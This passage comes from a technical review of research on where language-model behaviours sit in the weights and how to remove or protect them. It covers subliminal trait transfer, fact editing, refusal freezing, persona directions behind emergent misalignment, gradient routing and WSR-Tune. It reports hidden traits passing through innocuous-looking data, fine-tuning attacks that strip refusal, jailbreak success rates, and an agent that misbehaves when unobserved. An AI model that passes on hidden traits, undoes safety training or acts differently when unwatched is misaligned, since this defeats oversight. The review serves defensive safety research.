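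Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. In outline, the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step δ_T that lowers some loss L, for example by strengthening a preference for cats. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on any input x. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on x change with the weights near θ₀.

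- The teacher's outputs on x change by about Jδ_T.
- With a squared-error loss, the student's first step is δ_S = η JᵀJδ_T.
- The inner product of the two steps is δ_T · δ_S = η‖Jδ_T‖², which can't be negative.

The teacher's step δ_T points down the gradient of L, so the student's step also lowers L to first order, unless δ_T left the teacher's outputs on x unchanged. The proof holds for any input x, including number sequences and random noise.

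Suppose a trait has strength w₁, the output on number prompts is w₁ + w₂, and both weights start at 0 in both teacher and student. Training the teacher raises its w₁ to 0.1, so its number output is also 0.1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent moves both of its weights equally, to 0.05 each, so it acquires half the trait. But a student with a different initialization might output −w₁ + w₂ on number prompts. Matching the teacher would then move w₁ to −0.05 and w₂ to 0.05, which weakens the trait.

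The effect of training on an example can therefore be completely unrelated to the example's content. The effect depends on how the model's weights link two kinds of output, but a reader or a classifier such as WildGuard has access only to the text. Models also differ in which bad advice matters, which may be a milder case of the same thing.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) study small networks with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no purpose. A teacher network learns to recognise digits. A student network learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognises digits far better than chance. In their analysis, the number of extra outputs limits how much the student can learn from the teacher this way, because it caps the rank of the link between the two sets of outputs.

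The theorem covers less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of the whole run. A teacher that has moved further from its starting weights gives a stronger signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. The theorem fits the cat experiment even less well, making the result less mysterious but not predicting it. The teacher in that experiment has an instruction instead of new weights, so there is no δ_T, and the student learns from sampled numbers rather than the teacher's full outputs.

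In language models, the effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With a rank-32 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The rate fell to 12.9% when they removed the default system prompt, which had been present in training. The best rank varied by animal, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. For adapters below rank 64, the strongest singular direction of BA alone reproduced most of the effect.

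*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect from full fine-tuning in three models, and none from plain gradient descent, even when the training loss was comparably low. Yet the gradients on the teacher's numbers pointed weakly towards the trait. Such a weak push can be too small to change a model's answers, and whether it builds up appears to depend on the training method.

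Small changes to the data, such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers, also destroy the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). But the trait can be traced to particular parts of the data. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others, who identified the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ. When they left those tokens out of the student's training loss, the student no longer acquired the trait. They had to run the models to find the tokens, because the numbers themselves look like any others.

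## Does knowing where a behaviour sits show where to change or protect it?

Developers want to localise a behaviour mainly so that they can change it, or protect it while they change something else. Both uses depend on the assumption that the place where researchers find a behaviour is also the right place to intervene. This assumption failed in an early test on facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Later experiments on refusal and emergent misalignment have mostly given similar results for weights, although interventions on activations have worked better.

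### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared two procedures that Meng and others had developed. Causal tracing looks for the layers whose outputs carry a fact:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the layers' outputs.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
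3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token with the saved ones.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If the saved outputs raise the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, for example, the effect is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

The other procedure, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing the second matrix W of one MLP. Let k be the vector that enters W when the model reads the subject, and let v be an output that would make the model answer "Paris" instead. In its simplest form, the edit is

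W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The new matrix maps k to v and gives the same output as before for any input perpendicular to k. To limit side effects, ROME also uses statistics about how the model represents other subjects.

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on average tracing results. GPT-J has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this by editing 652 facts that GPT-J knows at nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers tracing effects had almost no relationship to success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the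 variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Average success varied little between layers. It was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% may come from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues report the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success, so the high success rates probably don't fully explain it. ROME's ability to rewrite a fact at almost any layer is also important in itself. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit.

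The formula shows why the two procedures can disagree. The term v − Wk cancels W's original output for the subject, so W doesn't have to contain the old fact. The edit succeeds as long as later layers turn v into the new answer. It would probably fail in the last layer, because no attention layer comes after it to carry the edited output from the subject to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Tracing shows which outputs contain enough information to recover the old answer, but earlier layers may have supplied that information.

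Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest task, they trained a layer so that the model gave the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing helped to predict success in that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

They point out that researchers often confirm a localisation by editing the place they found and checking that the behaviour changes. This doesn't show that the place is the only one that works, or the best one, unless the researchers also try the same edit elsewhere. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped two memorised abbreviations by editing the learned pieces of weight matrices they had found, but Bushnaq and colleagues' edit to a single such piece had more side effects than a LoRA adapter trained without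 any localisation.

### Freezing the weights behind refusal

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer could try to protect it by freezing those weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this with the weights whose deletion had removed refusal from Llama-2-chat models. Freezing them helped only when fine-tuning made small changes to the model, and cheap fine-tuning attacks still succeeded. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

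A variant of the toy refusal network shows how this could happen. Let x be 1 for a harmful request, and let the refusal score be

r = wx + vx, with w = 1 and v = 0

The network refuses when its score r exceeds one half. Deleting w stops the refusals and deleting v changes nothing, so we would correctly conclude from a pruning experiment that refusal depends on w alone. If we instead freeze w and train the network to comply, training lowers v, because the score responds to v exactly as it does to w. Once v reaches −1, the score is 0 and the network complies, even though w hasn't changed.

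The pruning score could not have flagged v. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, so a weight of zero scores zero however large its gradient. Such scores show which weights the model uses now, but protecting a behaviour depends on which weights training could use later.

Freezing 3% of a real model's weights still lets training change the other 97%. Training could add a signal that overrides refusal, as in the toy, or change earlier layers so that the frozen weights no longer receive the signs of a harmful request. The frozen set may also have been incomplete, since Yu and colleagues found several groups of weights that could each produce refusals. The failure of freezing doesn't show which of these happened.

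Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may erode safety so easily because few weights are critical for it. But freezing those weights did not prevent most of the damage, which weakens the idea that fine-tuning works mainly by changing them. The small number of critical weights does explain a different weakness, which is that deleting them effectively undermines safety. The importance scores were also useful for one edit. Removing the parts of the model that mattered least for safety slightly improved its resistance to attacks.

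Some defences described earlier protected refusal far better, which is consistent with this result because they constrain something different. Zhang and colleagues recompute the gradient of a refusal at every training step and block conflicting changes along its main directions, so their defence protects whatever affects refusal at that step, whereas freezing protects only what affected it before training. In the toy network, their defence would stop v from falling, because the gradient of the refusal score includes v even while v is zero.

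### Blocking a persona during training

Nadaf tested constraints on both activations and weights, using the persona directions he had extracted from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. There were up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If they form the columns of a matrix Q, and h is the residual stream, the constraint on activations replaces h with

h − QQᵀh

at every token throughout training. Gradients can't pass back through the removed directions either, so training gets no reward for using them at those layers.

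As the first section described, this cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions barely changed it. The rate was 0.0% at every checkpoint and 0.02% after a second pass through the data, compared with 25.3% without the constraint. The result was the same with advice about extreme sports, where the constraint cut the rate from 25.9% to 0.0%. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned worked much less well, reducing the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%. The directions therefore matter more for acquiring the misalignment than for expressing it afterwards, unless the later intervention was just weaker.

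The constraint also eliminated the narrow behaviour, cutting bad advice within the training subject from 90.2% of answers to none. Nadaf had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 5 points. But he measured both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so the loss isn't separate evidence. A model trained on harmless data kept its narrow behaviour completely under the constraint, but this means little for the same reason.

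The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that never became misaligned from one that can no longer play any bad character. Nadaf also switched the constraint off before testing, so the model may have learned to give bad advice only while the persona directions were missing, and their return may have restored its usual caution. Testing the trained model with the constraint still on would show whether that happened. The random control is weaker than it looks, because random directions carry much less of the model's activity than the persona directions.

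Other experiments suggest that the narrow behaviour can survive. Nadaf reports that a similar projection by Drake and Eberstadt, applied during LoRA training on insecure code, reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% while preserving the coding skill. With a random direction, the rate was 4.4%. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a related method by Casademunt and others, removes directions that a person has selected after inspecting what they represent. Drake and Eberstadt report that it cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Removing the leading directions without this inspection also destroyed the intended skill.

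The choice of narrow behaviour probably matters too. Writing insecure code is fairly distinct from having a malicious character, but reckless financial advice is something a malicious or careless character would give, so blocking the character may unavoidably block the advice.

### The same directions in the weights

To constrain the weights, Nadaf combined the persona directions from the three layers into one matrix U, with at most 12 columns. He trained LoRA adapters BA on the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, and at each step replaced the gradient of B with

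(I − UUᵀ)∇B

so that the adapters would not learn to write along the persona directions. This is the weight constraint that had no effect on broad misalignment (26.6% against 26.7%). The narrow rates were also similar, at 81.9% with the constraint and 80.1% without it.

He also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only UUᵀ∇B. The adapters could then write along at most 12 of 5,120 dimensions, yet 11.5% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned, and the narrow rate was 50.7%. In the weights, the persona directions are therefore partly sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, since an update kept out of them produces as much as usual.

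A constraint on weights may fail where one on activations succeeds because later layers can turn a permitted change into a change along the persona direction. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, p for the persona and q for something else, and a later layer already adds q to p. The constraint on weights lets an update in an early layer write only to q. If the update adds (p, q) = (0, 1) to the stream, the later layer turns this into (1, 1), so the persona becomes active without the update writing to p. Removing p from the activations after the later layer gives (0, 1) again. The rank-one adapter described earlier may work this way, because it caused misalignment even though its output was nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction at its own layer.

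Nadaf makes a related argument. He used the activation directions as weight directions without conversion, and he says the resulting subspace overlaps with the weight directions that matter for misalignment about as much as expected by chance. However, that measurement came from an earlier version of the experiment, and he can no longer reproduce it from the surviving records. Even if it is correct, it shows only that this way of choosing weight directions fails, and other choices might work.

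Comparing the two experiments is also harder because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrices and the weight experiment only two. This difference can't explain why the weight constraint had no effect, since training the same two kinds without the constraint still produced plenty of misalignment. But running both constraints on the same set of matrices would make a cleaner comparison.

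Nadaf also tried a better-informed choice of weight directions, the eight main output directions shared by the updates of three published misaligned models. When he fine-tuned the model normally, these directions held 17.1% of the squared size of the adapters' B matrices, compared with the 0.16% expected by chance. Blocking them during training reduced the share to 0.08%.

Yet the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. With 700 answers from each model, chance would often produce a difference that large. The model's preference for misaligned answers, measured as a difference in log-probability, fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. Both changes are small, since each published model's update raised this preference by about 30 nats. Training evidently produced nearly the same behaviour without the directions it would normally have used, much as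 it did without changing the weights that Wei and colleagues froze.

The constraint had a larger effect on the model's preference for staying in character over refusing, which it was not meant to change. On prompts such as writing a villain's dialogue, that preference fell from 9.3 to 3.5 nats, compared with 9.6 when random directions were blocked. The eight directions also may not be specific to misalignment, since he didn't check whether harmless fine-tuning favours them too.

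### Edits after training

Constraining every fine-tuning run is impractical if someone else has already trained the model, so it would be useful to remove misalignment from the finished weights. Nadaf tried three edits, which all delete what certain matrices write along chosen directions:

W ← (I − UUᵀ)W

He compared the log-probabilities of fixed answers before and after each edit and didn't have the edited models write their own answers. He concludes that all three edits failed, but only one was made to a misaligned model.

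For that edit, he took the three published models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and subtracted the part of each update that lay along the persona directions. Their preference for misaligned answers fell by only 0.03 to 0.15 nats, out of the roughly 30 nats each update had added. But the subtracted part was only 0.3% of the update. If this is a share of the squared size, as seems likely, it is close to what any 12 directions would hold by chance (12/5,120, or 0.23%). This supports the claim that the persona directions are a poor guide to the weights, without relying on the measurement that he can't reproduce. However, because the edit left almost the whole update in place, its failure is weak evidence about whether a better-chosen edit could work. Subtracting the eight directions that hold much more of such updates would be a fairer test, which he hasn't yet tried.

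Nadaf used another edit to test whether a general tendency to misbehave can be separated from the ability to depict a bad character. He extracted a direction for each from the original model, removed from the misbehaviour direction whatever it shared with the character direction, and deleted what remained from six matrices. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats, and the preference for staying in character fell by 0.46. The edit shows no sign of selectively reducing misbehaviour, but the difference between the two drops is too uncertain to rule that out.

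In the remaining edit, he deleted the persona directions from the same six matrices of the original model, then extracted them again from the edited model's activations. About 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had deleted, which he describes as the structure re-forming. But he didn't train the model after the edit, so nothing had re-formed in the weights. The other 90 of the model's 96 matrices that write to the residual stream could still write along these directions. The result shows that deleting the directions from six matrices doesn't remove them from the activations, which is much less surprising than a structure re-forming.

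### Suppressed or removed?

Nadaf designed the last edit to test whether a behaviour is gone or only suppressed. A suppressed behaviour doesn't appear in ordinary tests but is easy to bring back. For example, the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned regained much of their ability to write harmful answers after training on 30 examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return when prompts resembled the training data. According to Nadaf, Schreiber and Goldstein report in an appendix that stopping training early removed misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another.

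To measure how hard it was to bring the behaviour back, he added the leading persona direction to the activations in increasing doses. If the edit had truly removed the behaviour, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than the original. Both models needed a dose of 0.15 times the residual stream's typical length to raise the preference for misaligned answers by 4 nats. Above that dose, the preference rose 21% faster in the edited model. A random direction had almost no effect.

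This is a sensible question to ask of any claimed fix, but the test doesn't suit the edit. The edit changed only the matrices that normally write the direction, and adding the direction by hand bypasses them. Later layers still respond to the direction as before, so even an edit that stopped every matrix from writing it could fail the test. Retraining the edited model or searching for prompts that trigger the behaviour would better test whether the model can misbehave by itself. Nadaf tried one trigger prompt, but he reports in the main text that the resulting change passed the threshold for the behaviour's return and in an appendix that it didn't.

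### Steering away can backfire

A developer who knows the persona direction might push the model away from it during training, instead of removing that direction from the activations. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. At the stronger of two settings, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. In the first seed, it rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at the weaker setting and 51.2% at the stronger. Pushing the model along a random direction gave 15.5–19.4% misalignment, so the increase is specific to the persona direction.

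They explain this as compensation. Suppose the weights produce a persona of strength c, starting at 0, and the training data fit best when later layers receive a strength of 1. The table shows the value of c learned under each intervention, which is the persona's strength once the intervention stops.

| Intervention during training | Strength later layers receive | Strength c that the weights learn |
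|---|---|---|
| None | c | 1 |
| Steering away by 2 | c − 2 | 3 |
| Steering towards by 1 | c + 1 | 0 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |

Steering away from the persona during training makes the weights learn a stronger persona than they otherwise would, because they have to compensate for the steering. Projection sets the persona's strength to 0 whatever c is, so changing c can't improve the fit and training doesn't change it. Steering towards the persona supplies the strength needed to fit the data, so the weights don't have to learn it. Preventative steering, a method by Runjin Chen and others, relies on this effect. The effect may also explain why Drake and Eberstadt saw no extra misalignment when they steered a model towards the persona while training it on code, though models of this size rarely become misaligned from code anyway.

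The toy model leaves out other ways of fitting the data. Nadaf cites two studies that penalised the use of persona directions or features, and in both the model eventually learned to fit the data in other ways. His own projection kept working for two passes through the data. This may mean that a strict constraint is harder to get around than a penalty, but the studies used different models and data.

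He also argues that the difference between projection and steering explains why one reduces misalignment and the other increases it. He points out that Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% by projection, using the same medical data and full fine-tuning. But they appear to have applied projection to a finished 32-billion-parameter model, whereas they steered a 7-billion-parameter model during training, so timing and model size could also have contributed. Projecting the direction out of the smaller model during training would allow a direct comparison.

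## Can training give a behaviour its own weights?

The methods described so far look for the weights behind a behaviour after a model has learned it. Developers could instead choose the weights before training and make the model learn the behaviour there. They would then know which weights to delete without a pruning score or a learned decomposition.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this:

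1. Choose a region of the network, such as a group of neurons, and label some of the data that teach the capability meant for that region.
2. Run the whole network on each example as usual.
3. When computing gradients for a labelled example, multiply those outside the region by 0, so that only the chosen weights learn from it.
4. Train normally on all other examples.
5. After training, delete the region to remove the capability, or adjust it to control the capability.

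Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and developers plan to delete b. On a hazardous question the model outputs a + b, and the right answer is 1. The loss is ½(a + b − 1)², so the gradient for each weight is a + b − 1. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Training | Gradients used for a and b | a | b | Output | Output without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary step | −1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
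| One masked step instead | 0, −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A second masked step | 0, −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Then an ordinary step on an unlabelled example | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |

Deleting b leaves half the answer after the ordinary step and none of it after the masked steps. The last row shows why developers may need to label only part of the data. By then b supplies most of the answer, so the remaining error is small and the unlabelled example changes a only slightly. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If the unlabelled example had come first, a would have risen to 0.5.

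### The first demonstrations

The original experiments used small networks. One was an autoencoder, which compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could rebuild 5–9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

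In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the gradients for the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. The tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also came to align with that coordinate, although their gradients had not been routed there. The researchers then trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to confine what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees to one region of the network. When only some of these stories had labels, deleting that region removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than data filtering did, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. When all of them had labels, the ability was harder to restore by retraining after filtering than after deletion. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

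An older design called DEMix, which has one MLP for labelled stories and another for everything else, failed when labels were incomplete. Only one of the two MLPs runs at a time. In the toy model, this is like switching b off for an unlabelled example, so the error is still 1 and a learns the answer by itself. Absorption therefore seems to require the chosen region to stay active on unlabelled data.

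A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gave a less clear result. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text, more than the 1.69 on virology text. The damage looked specific to virology only after a little retraining on web text and two virology examples, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

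The remaining demonstration separated two behaviours instead of two subjects. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid and could finish at a diamond or a ghost, but its supervisor could see which one it reached only some of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to avoid ghosts when the supervisor could see them and to seek nearby ones otherwise. Routing trained the two behaviours into separate modules, so the diamond module could control the agent with the other module off. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the other methods with six times as much. Cloud and colleagues caution that the approach requires the agent to behave coherently once the other module is off, which won't always be true.

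### Routing during pretraining

Later work applied the idea to pretraining. The original method masks the gradients of activations, which also changes what the remaining weights learn, and it still lets labelled text alter some matrices that write to the residual stream. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead use selective gradient masking (SGTM). For labelled text, they compute every gradient normally, then set the gradients of weights outside the region to zero. For text confidently labelled harmless, they switch the region off while the model runs, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model as usual.

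SGTM was tested on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The aim was to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The region set aside for biology consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. SGTM was compared with a weak filter, which leaves only biology articles out of the training data, and a strict one, which also leaves out articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

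The table expresses each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute would do equally well. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring performance on biology back to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
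| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved more of the related sciences than the strict one. It did worse than both filters on general knowledge, where they beat even ordinary training because they use the saved compute on other articles. Relearning was much slower than after RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject and took only 50 steps to undo. SGTM may still have removed some of the biology only superficially. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the SGTM model relearned biology faster at first and then at the same rate.

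A developer might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users, such as medical researchers. But stricter isolation leaves the complete model less able to learn the isolated subject. The complete SGTM model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85% even before deletion, because biology articles could train only a tiny part of it. Enlarging that part lowered the penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

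*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method designed around this trade-off. For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a module made up of a small extra MLP in every layer. On virology text, for example, the main network and the virology module both run. The module learns from every batch of that text, while the main network learns from only a chosen share. Developers can later switch any combination of modules on or off.

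In an 800-million-parameter model, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. It was also about as effective at preventing the model from relearning the subject when fine-tuned on roughly half a million tokens of it, though the researchers expect that much more data would bring partial recovery, even in filtered models. GRAM stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, the gap in performance on the removed subjects, compared with unfiltered training, grew with model size. GRAM can produce five combinations of subjects from one training run, while filtering would need five runs.

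### Missing and wrong labels

Much of the case for routing depends on how it handles imperfect labels, since filtering would usually be simpler if labels were perfect. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage into the remaining weights was equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A filtered model, by contrast, learns from everything the filter misses. Roland and colleagues also report that routing removes capabilities far better than filtering when only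 part of the data is labelled.

These Spanish stories were a random sample, but a real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as hazardous advice written in slang. The California and virology experiments give some evidence that absorption extends to related unlabelled material, but they don't show how far.

If the classifier labels harmless text as hazardous, training on that text updates only the region that developers will delete. Filtering loses the mislabelled text too. Shilov and colleagues varied the rate of these errors together with the rate of Spanish text that the classifier missed. In most settings, SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering did, although the difference shrank as the classifier got worse.

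The most damaging error is probably putting hazardous text in the confidently harmless group. SGTM switches the chosen region off for that group, so absorption can't help and the remaining weights have to learn the material, as in DEMix. The bilingual experiments put only English text in this group, so they don't measure the error. A developer can limit the risk by keeping the group small. In the Wikipedia experiment, it held only a tenth of the non-biology text.

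Labels also have to exist before training. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability afterwards would need to repeat pretraining or use one of the less robust methods for finished models.

### Skills that other data also teach

Routing can't remove what a model learns from the rest of its data. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM by training a 26-million-parameter model on stories sorted by topic. With the module for deadline stories turned off, the model handled those stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. A model never trained on deadline stories reached 65%, so nearly all of this ability came from other stories. Topics overlapped on Wikipedia too, where even the weak filter slightly hurt performance on related sciences.

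Most safety behaviours probably share more with ordinary text than biology does. The language-model experiments isolate subjects or languages, which developers can label document by document. They don't test whether a model can learn deception or the broad part of emergent misalignment in separate weights. Deception can appear in answers to almost any prompt, so it is unclear which examples a developer would label.

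### New coordinates for existing weights

Models usually learn to refuse after pretraining, and developers who fine-tune a released model can't retroactively route refusal into its own weights. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) instead propose changing the coordinates used to describe the weights. They argue that safety is spread over many individual weights, so if only some are frozen, later training can still damage it through the others.

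For example, a refusal score might be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. A harmful request with the input (1, 1) then scores 2. If only w₁ is frozen, training can still cancel this score by changing w₂, as in the previous section's toy network. The sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference d = w₁ − w₂ describe the same weights. The harmful request scores s, and an input of (1, −1) scores d. Freezing s therefore protects the refusal completely and leaves d free to learn a task that uses the other input.

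Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for each matrix W:

1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and record the activations that enter W.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main perpendicular directions of these activations, which form the columns of a matrix U.
3. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU. The model computes the same outputs, because W = W̃Uᵀ.
4. Find the 10% of entries in W̃ with the largest gradients on the refusals, freeze them, and train the rest on the new task.

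To support the argument, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B while freezing different shares of the weights most relevant to safety. They then attacked it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't start with a refusal phrase. The average success rate was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7%. Freezing ordinary weights therefore helps a good deal, but even freezing 50% of them protects less than freezing 10% in the new coordinates.

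The next table shows results for a different starting model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training on school maths problems. SafeInstr mixes refusals into the new data, and *AsFT* penalises changes perpendicular to the alignment direction. The protected neurons and output directions come from Wei and colleagues' procedures for finding safety-critical parts.

| Method | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
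|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| SafeInstr | 13.6% | 38.4% |
| *AsFT* | 5.3% | 19.7% |
| Protecting safety-critical neurons | 15.8% | 40.3% |
| Protecting safety-critical output directions | 15.1% | 39.4% |
| Freezing important weights, ordinary coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

WSR-Tune had the best combined score for safety and accuracy on all six chat models in the main comparisons. It beat the best earlier defence by a wide margin on Llama-2-13B-Chat (12.3 points against 4.8), but by only about 0.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

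In Llama-2-7B-Chat, however, most of the improvement came from choosing important weights to freeze, and the new coordinates added only 2.3 points. Some of that could be noise, because attack success was 8.4% instead of 6.9% when the researchers reordered the rows of W̃ and flipped some of their signs. Apart from rounding, this shouldn't affect training, since the method freezes the same entries and the optimiser takes the same steps. The much larger gap in the freezing experiment is better evidence for the new coordinates.

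It is also uncertain how they help. Freezing 1% of the entries in W̃ protected refusal as well as freezing 10% did (6.8% attack success). Adam rescales each entry's step separately, so writing the weights in new coordinates changes training even if nothing is frozen. Training in those coordinates without freezing any entries would show how much of the protection comes from the change of coordinates.

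The new coordinates also don't fully separate refusal from the task. Kim and colleagues measured the share of the activations' squared size that lay along the frozen directions. It was 53% for safety examples and 36% for maths problems, compared with 32% and 29% in ordinary coordinates. The new coordinates are therefore more selective, but protecting refusal still restricts much of what the maths training can use.

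The new tasks in these experiments, such as maths, medical questions and news classification, were all harmless. Wei and colleagues found that freezing safety-critical weights failed against inexpensive fine-tuning attacks, and WSR-Tune leaves 90% of the entries in each matrix it rewrites free to change. Training the protected model on harmful answers would test whether the new coordinates protect against deliberate attacks as well as ordinary fine-tuning.
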